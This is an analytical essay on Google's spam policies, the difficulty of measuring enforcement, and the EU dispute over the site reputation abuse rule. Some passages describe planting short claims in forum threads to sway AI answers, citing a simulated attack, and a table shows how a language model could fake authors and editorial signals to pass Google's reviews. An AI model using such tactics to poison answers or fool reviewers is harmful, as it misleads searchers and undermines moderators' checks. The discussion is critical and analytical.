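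Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that Google had already withdrawn some AI Overviews in January, after the *Guardian* found inaccurate health information in answers to some liver-related searches. The new wording of the spam policies concerns publishers, and an AI answer can be wrong without anyone having tried to manipulate it.

It is unclear how Google will enforce the new wording. In June, Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* reported that Google had not said whether it would use a dedicated update or rely on SpamBrain and manual reviews. It was also unclear how Google distinguishes earned mentions from engineered ones. A supplement company that sends free capsules to bloggers and asks for a link breaks the link rule. If it asks only for an honest review and ten bloggers praise the capsule,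 an AI answer may recommend it even though the company has not clearly broken a rule.

Ordinary enforcement probably affects AI answers anyway. GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), an analysis by a search consultancy, says a site demoted by a spam update can also drop out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and out of ChatGPT when ChatGPT bases its answers on Google's results. This would help against sites that exist to spam, but not against an otherwise respectable site that hosts one planted claim.

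### Spam in other people's threads

Google's penalties apply to pages and sites, but a seller who plants a comment in a popular Reddit thread owns neither the page nor the site. Removing the thread from the results would punish the forum and its honest members. Google helped make such threads valuable when it changed its ranking between May and November 2023 to favour answers from ordinary people. Spammers then began putting links in the places the new ranking favoured, as the consultant Lily Ray told Fortune (2024).

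In late October 2026, Google expanded its advice for platforms that host users' content. The new passages, reproduced in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026), mention tools that let people publish shared pages, AI-generated content or web apps. If users create pages to share by link, Google recommends keeping those pages out of its index by default. It also suggests alerts for sudden jumps in new public pages and for cases where a few users create a large share of them.

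Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (UGC stands for user-generated content), reads this as a sign of broader manual actions. Google's stated aim was narrower, to help platforms keep pages not meant for search out of the index and spot spam earlier. Similar advice prompted similar speculation in 2021, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Increase Enforcement On User Generated Content Spam With Penalties?* asked whether Google was signalling a crackdown. Mueller replied that the approach was not new. Google had by then already penalised companies as large as Sprint and Mozilla over spam from their users.

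The suggested alerts should catch someone who creates thousands of pages on a free platform, but they would miss the attack that Zhang and colleagues simulated, in which adding about 13 words to an existing page was often enough. Such a comment adds no page and causes no jump in the platform's figures, so catching it still depends on the forum's moderators.

### Google's 45%

In *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), Google predicted that its March 2024 core update and earlier work would together cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. On 26 April, it raised the figure to 45%.

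Google did not explain how it measured the 45% reduction in low-quality results or give the starting level. A 45% cut would leave 5.5 low-quality results in every 100 if there had been 10 before, but 22 if there had been 40. The figure also covers work on the ranking systems going back to 2022, so the reduction cannot all be attributed to Google's spam rules, and the rule on borrowed site reputation had not yet taken effect. Google could count only the pages that its raters or software recognised as low-quality, so a polished article under an invented doctor's name would probably have counted as a good result both before and after the update.

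### Independent tracking

Companies such as Semrush and Moz run tools that check a set of searches every day and measure how much the order of results has changed, but not whether the results have improved. Replacing ten spam sites with ten other spam sites produces the same reading as replacing them with ten hospital sites.

The dates are also uncertain. On 19 June 2026, complaints rose sharply on "black hat" forums, where people discuss rule-breaking SEO, while most ranking trackers showed little change, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). Google announced its June spam update on 24 June. *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) suggests that the update began before the announcement and was wider than usual. If so, a before-and-after comparison split at 24 June counts part of the effect as "before". A core update had also ended on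 2 June, and rankings had moved again between 8 and 12 June.

End dates are no more exact. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google August 2025 Spam Update To Probably Finish Tomorrow* (2025) reported that Mueller wrote in September 2025 that Google would "probably mark it complete tomorrow". In *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*, Schwartz (2026) identified three waves of movement during the two weeks of that update, but said he could not rule out other changes by Google in that time.

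The startup Causal shows how hard it is to explain one site's decline. The marketer Jake Ward described copying the list of pages on Exceljet, a spreadsheet tutorial site, and using AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for Causal. Causal's traffic fell from about 610,000 visits in early October 2023 to 190,000 by mid-December, according to figures from The Decoder cited by Rijo. A spam update ran from 4 to 20 October, Google was still adjusting its ranking to favour ordinary people's posts, and Ward's boast drew attention to the site in late November. Any of these could have contributed. The fall came before Google introduced the scaled content rule, so if Google did act against the site, it evidently did not need that rule.

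Tracking many sites at once gives better evidence. *Google May 2026 Core Update Analysis* (Solis, 2026) used data from the search-tracking company Sistrix to examine the websites whose visibility changed most in the US and the UK. It found that visibility often moved towards the type of source that best matched what searchers wanted. The analysis covers a core update, and its measurements began on 26 May, five days after the rollout started. Because it selected the biggest winners and losers, it also leaves out sites that did the same things but whose visibility did not change.

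### Consultants' case studies

Consultants provide much of the detail about which sites lost rankings. One consultancy, GSQi, describes four unnamed sites that fell in August 2026. The first, on a subject where bad advice could seriously harm readers, lost its rankings for over 200,000 queries. Its pages mixed template-generated text with passages that appeared to be AI-written. The second, built automatically from Amazon's product data, lost rankings for more than 14,000 queries. The third had 1.5 million pages in Google's index, about 85% of them made from templates. The fourth had grown to over 250,000 pages, and its main links sent visitors to an even riskier site.

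The four cases closely match the spam described in Google's published rules, so spam is a plausible explanation for the falls. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, also cites reports that the August update caught mass-produced AI text. But GSQi chose its examples from sites that had dropped and from companies that asked for help. If 1,000 sites published AI text in bulk and 50 of them fell, a consultant who examined only those 50 would find AI text on every one and miss the 950 that kept their rankings. None of GSQi's four cases involves an invented expert or a quotation obtained for its link, so they don't show whether Google has become better at catching those.

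A fairer test would use a set of searches chosen in advance, with Google's results saved for months before and after an update. Judges who did not know the dates would then rate the pages. The same searches on Bing would serve as a control, because a Google update does not change Bing's rankings. If poor pages fell from 12% to 8% of results on Google but only from 12% to 11% on Bing, the update might account for about three of the four percentage points. Bevendorff and colleagues tracked product-review searches on both engines for a year, but their study ended before the March 2024 rules, and review spam repeatedly left the results and came back during that year.

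### Recovery and honest sites

Google says a demoted site's rankings may improve once its software detects, over a period of months, that the site now complies. GSQi reports seeing such recoveries but doubts that the Amazon site will recover unless it is rebuilt from scratch. These accounts may overstate how often sites recover, because owners whose sites closed have no recovery to report. In its guidance on spam updates, Google doesn't say what share of sites recover or what share it demotes by mistake.

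Schwartz warned in *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (2026) that any update may cause collateral damage, and Google's own rules show how some of it can happen. If a large fraction of the sites on a free web host are spam, Google may take action against the whole service, including its honest customers. Someone who buys a site can inherit a manual action caused by the previous owner, and then has to fix the problem and ask for a review. GSQi's third site fell across all its sections, including those with apparently genuine user posts.

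Ray (2026) writes in *Prediction* that some companies do not know that the tactics they or their SEO agencies use violate Google's guidelines. Ray expects Google to act next against scaled AI content, fake authors and tactics for gaming AI answers. Even an honest clinic would be at risk if its agency had invented a co-author for its articles.

Even a low error rate could affect many sites. If Google's software checked 10 million honest sites and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would demote 10,000 of them. Google notifies site owners of manual actions and lets them appeal, but an owner whose site the software has flagged by mistake receives no message and may have no way to tell the mistake from an ordinary fall in the rankings.

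## Enforcement record: the dispute over borrowed site reputation

Large publishers used their trade associations, lawyers and access to regulators to oppose the rule on borrowed site reputation that Google announced in March 2024.

The rule targets an arrangement in which an outside company pays a trusted site to host its pages, typically discount codes, product reviews or rankings of casinos. The pages rank higher there than they would on the supplier's own site, because Google generally presumes that a page matches the rest of its domain. Marketers call this parasite SEO. Google's examples include a medical site with a "best casinos" page and an education site with payday loan reviews that the supplier also places on other sites. Unlike the newspapers that were deceived into quoting invented gardeners, these hosts know that they are renting out a reputation their own staff earned.

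### What happened to the publishers

Google gave sites two months' notice and began issuing manual actions on 6 May 2024. According to PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026), Forbes removed its coupon directory that month, and Forbes Advisor, its section of financial advice and comparisons, lost significant rankings in September. PPC Land gives no traffic figures and does not show that a manual action caused the September losses.

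Enforcement reached continental Europe in January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) quoted an observer in Italy who found that every section run by an outside supplier had disappeared from a set of results, except the one on the news agency Ansa's site. Days later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reported that a search for discount codes used to return many news sites but no longer had third-party content near the top. Because pages of the same kind disappeared together, Google's action is a much more likely cause than a fall in any one site's quality. Screenshots of the results, however, do not show how many visitors the publishers lost.

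The most detailed account of lasting damage comes from Richard Reeves, who runs Britain's Association of Online Publishers. Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy*, quotes Reeves on an unnamed publisher that dropped its coupon suppliers and brought the work in-house as soon as Google announced the policy. The publisher still received a manual action, and its voucher traffic never recovered. If Reeves is right, Google penalised a section that no longer had an outside supplier. The section may also have ranked on the site's standing all along and been unable to do well without it.

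### How the rule tightened

The original rule covered third-party pages published "with little or no first-party oversight or involvement", as quoted in Click Intelligence's *Google site reputation abuse policy starts*. A publisher could therefore comply by supervising the third party.

On 19 November 2024, Google stopped accepting a host's oversight of third-party content as a defence against its site reputation abuse policy. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google said it had reviewed licensing deals, partial ownership and "white-label" services, in which a supplier builds a section and the host puts its name on it. It concluded that no amount of involvement by the host changed the third-party nature of the content or made it fair to exploit the host's ranking signals.

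Google also told publishers that moving a penalised section to another folder on the same domain would not solve the problem, and that moving it to another established site could transfer the problem there. It said that moving the section to a new domain with no reputation was "far less likely to be an issue", so the same casino page could be spam on one site and acceptable on another.

Google's 2024 wording treated a newspaper that tested every discount code the same as one that rented out a folder and never looked at it. That is consistent if the offence is borrowing a reputation, but a site's reputation is evidence about a new page mainly because the same people check both. Google had a practical reason for ignoring the difference in supervision, since any host can claim to supervise its partners, and it said it did not take such claims at face value.

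### The case in Brussels

In April 2025 four press associations called on the European Commission to act against the policy. ActMeraki, a German media company, made a similar complaint to the Commission. In the European Publishers Council's *European Press Publishers Call for EC Measures Against Google's "Site Reputation Abuse"*, the associations reported sharp drops in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and Italy, particularly for pages by commercial partners and freelancers. They gave no figures, and said many media organisations were keeping quiet for fear of retaliation. That fear could explain the missing figures, but it also makes the losses hard to check.

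On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened proceedings against Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places special duties on the largest online platforms. *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content*, published by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, closely follows the Commission's announcement. The Commission said its monitoring had found indications that Google was demoting publishers' sites when they included content from commercial partners. It said the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites and content".

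The case rests on Articles 6(5) and 6(12), which require fair and non-discriminatory ranking and access to the search engine. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% if repeated. The Commission had not found a breach when it opened the case. *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results* (Euronews, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google was suspected of applying the policy to news in a "non-justified way".

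Google's Pandu Nayak answered the same day in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*. When a payday lender pays a respected site to carry its pages, Nayak argued, readers and Google's systems both treat those pages as the respected site's own. He also argued that paying for that position pushes down competitors who publish their own work on their own sites. This second argument applies even when the hosted pages are accurate. An independent coupon site can rank below a newspaper's coupon pages even if both offer working codes, because the newspaper has a century of reporting behind it. Nayak added that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied. That ruling supports Google's account of its enforcement, although it does not bind the Commission.

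Publishers replied that hosted content pays for journalism. News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) parodies Nayak's post almost line by line, and describes a respected local paper that runs a partner's pages to fund its newsroom. The association accepts that the publisher is trying "to monetise its reputation". Both sides therefore agree that the publisher is selling its reputation, but disagree about whether it is entitled to.

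Publishers' need for revenue does not show that the pages deserve their rank. Google's rule also allows advertorials that a publication promotes to its own readers, so the income at stake comes mainly from search visitors. The publishers have stronger arguments about how Google applied the rule. They say its penalties were opaque and inconsistent, and hit sites that kept full editorial control. Reeves points out that Google counts freelancers as third parties without saying how much freelance work is safe, so publishers can't be sure whom they can hire. Google has said that freelance work breaks the rule only if the publisher is also exploiting its site's ranking signals, but publishers have to trust Google to judge their motives correctly.

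Thomas Höppner, the complainants' lawyer, made the most serious accusation, that Google launched its own coupon services directly after penalising its rivals. If so, Google had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the timing alone does not establish that it wrote the rule for that reason.

Some independent publishers sided with Google. The content strategist Lars Lofgren complained that Brussels was protecting big publishers' spam revenue, while nobody had helped the thousands of independent sites that Google's earlier ranking changes had ruined. PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers spam revenue while small sites burned* contrasts the Commission's investigation with the meeting Google held for owners of those sites, which produced no immediate remedy. A coupon folder on a newspaper's site and an independent coupon site compete for the same few places in search results, so relief for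 one takes visitors from the other.

### Two regimes since 30 August 2026

Google offered the Commission concessions in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026). In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the same law, the Digital Markets Act, for favouring its own services in search and restricting businesses that sell through Google Play (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). That decision did not rule on the publishers' complaint.

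On 28 August, with two days' notice, Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) split enforcement by the searcher's location. For people searching outside the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), a manual action still lowers or removes the affected pages. Inside the area, manual actions have no effect, and Google lifted the ones it had already imposed. Google may instead separate the section from its host so that, over time, it ranks on its own merits. A newspaper's coupon pages can therefore be demoted under this policy in New York but not in Paris, whether the newspaper is French or American.

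Separation and demotion can have very different effects. Suppose, with invented scores, that a newspaper's standing adds 40 points to any page it hosts and that the best independent coupon site scores 50. A hosted section worth 30 points by itself scores 70 and outranks that site, but after separation it scores 30 and ranks below it. A section worth 55 would still outrank the site after separation, whereas a manual action could remove both sections from the results. Separation removes only the host's contribution, so it is the more accurate remedy if Google can measure the section's own merit.

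Before the new European procedure, Google described systems in November 2024 that treat a section starkly different from the rest of its site as a standalone site. It said this was not a demotion. The new procedure is not automatic. A separated section does not lose the host site's signals immediately, and Google does not say how long that takes.

Site owners everywhere still receive a notice and can ask for reconsideration. For sites in the EEA, Google promises quick answers with fuller reasons. Eligible sites that still disagree can take the dispute to mediation. But as PPC Land points out, Google does not define eligibility, name a mediator or say whether the result would bind it in its announcement.

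In Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor the new one, but he did not say the case was closed. "Repeal" overstates the change, because Google kept the policy everywhere and withdrew one consequence of it in 30 countries.

The less noticed change applies worldwide, not only in Europe. Google's reviewers now ask whether a section has "sufficient input, editorial oversight, or contribution from the host site" to count as part of that site. Publishers can again cite their involvement as a defence, which Google had abolished in November 2024.

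### How easily AI could stage the review factors

Google lists four factors for these reviews and says none is necessary or sufficient. All four are signs that the host controls the section. A supplier with a language model could produce most of them, especially since the host is paid and so has a reason to help.

| Factor | How to stage it | What remains costly |
|---|---|---|
| The design matches the host's | Copy the host's template, or ask for it | Almost nothing |
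| The quality matches the host's | Have a model write clean prose in the house style | Testing the products or codes |
| Somebody takes responsibility | Invent an author with a portrait and biography | A real editor's willingness to answer for the page |
| The text does not appear elsewhere | Have a model write a new version for each host | Almost nothing |

Google would probably act against only one of its three worked examples, an unsigned, copied article about CBD oils on a business publication's site. A language model could rewrite the text and invent a byline in a minute. If the publication then added a disclosure, named an editor and put a link in a menu, the article would look much more like an acceptable one, but its advice about CBD would be no better.

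In the second example, a freelancer produces a cooking section for a news site, including interviews with celebrity chefs and links to shops that pay commission. Google is unlikely to act, because the author is named, the news site accepts editorial responsibility and the interviews are specific to the site. An invented freelancer could appear to meet these conditions. The chefs are a better safeguard than the byline, since they are real people who might object to interviews they never gave.

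In the third example, which is harder to fake, a publisher and a specialist provider jointly run a coupon section that readers can reach from the home page. They sort the codes for that publication's readers, mention some of them in other articles or newsletters, and deal with complaints about codes that fail. Google is also unlikely to act here. AI agents could do much of this work, but readers would still get a useful service if the agents removed dead codes and answered complaints. In strategic classification research, this would count as improving rather than gaming.

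A link on the home page also comes closest to meeting Spence's condition. A publisher risks little by linking to a good coupon section there, but linking to a casino ranking could drive away regular readers and advertisers. That deterrent is weak for an owner who has bought a fading news brand to fill it with gambling links, because such an owner has few loyal readers to lose. PPC Land associates this kind of purchase with Press Gazette's investigation of a company called Clickout Media.

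Google's reviewers can also consider other evidence, such as third-party marketing material for manipulating rankings. Companies that sell places on trusted sites have to tell buyers what they offer, just as blog networks have to link to their customers. A brochure that promises a newspaper's ranking power is stronger evidence of manipulation than a missing byline.

### Comparing the two regions

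Since 30 August, a page with a manual action has been penalised in one region but not the other. In *The Same Penalized Page Ranks in Paris and Vanishes in New York* (2026), the SEO vendor On-Page.ai advised publishers to use this difference by splitting their Google search data by country and comparing daily visits to the penalised section from July onwards. In early September it reported that nobody had published such a comparison, and none seems to have appeared since.

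The calculation is simple. Let E₀ and E₁ be visits from EEA searchers before and after the change, and N₀ and N₁ the same for searchers elsewhere. The effect is

(E₁ / E₀) ÷ (N₁ / N₀)

In an invented example, if European visits rose from 100 to 400 a day while other visits rose from 1,000 to 1,100, the change multiplied European visits by about 3.6 (4 divided by 1.1).

The August spam update, which ended nine days before the split, applied everywhere, so it should largely cancel out, but changes confined to Europe will not. *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 8 September that Google had altered its European results in other ways to comply with the DMA. A researcher could adjust for such changes by making the same calculation for unpenalised parts of the same sites. If those parts grew by 20% in Europe and 10% elsewhere,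 the estimated effect would fall from 3.6 to about 3.3. Independent coupon sites would make a poor control group because they lose places whenever a newspaper's section returns.

Visits would show how much publishers lost to the penalty, but that is only part of the dispute. To test Nayak's claim about competitors, researchers would also have to track where independent sites rank. To test the claim about readers, they would need people to check whether the discount codes work and the health advice is sound, without knowing which region the results came from. Ireland and the United Kingdom would be useful to compare because they share a language and only Ireland is in the EEA. The same searches could show whether Google's AI answers cite hosted sections more often in Ireland.

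The timing of the measurements matters because Google separates a section from its host's reputation gradually. A section might recover in September, when the manual action lifts, then lose rankings over the following months. Publishers who deleted their sections in 2024 have nothing left to recover, so the comparison would miss their losses. Others may sign new deals now that the European penalty has ended, so a later measurement would mix the effect on old pages with the effect of adding new ones.
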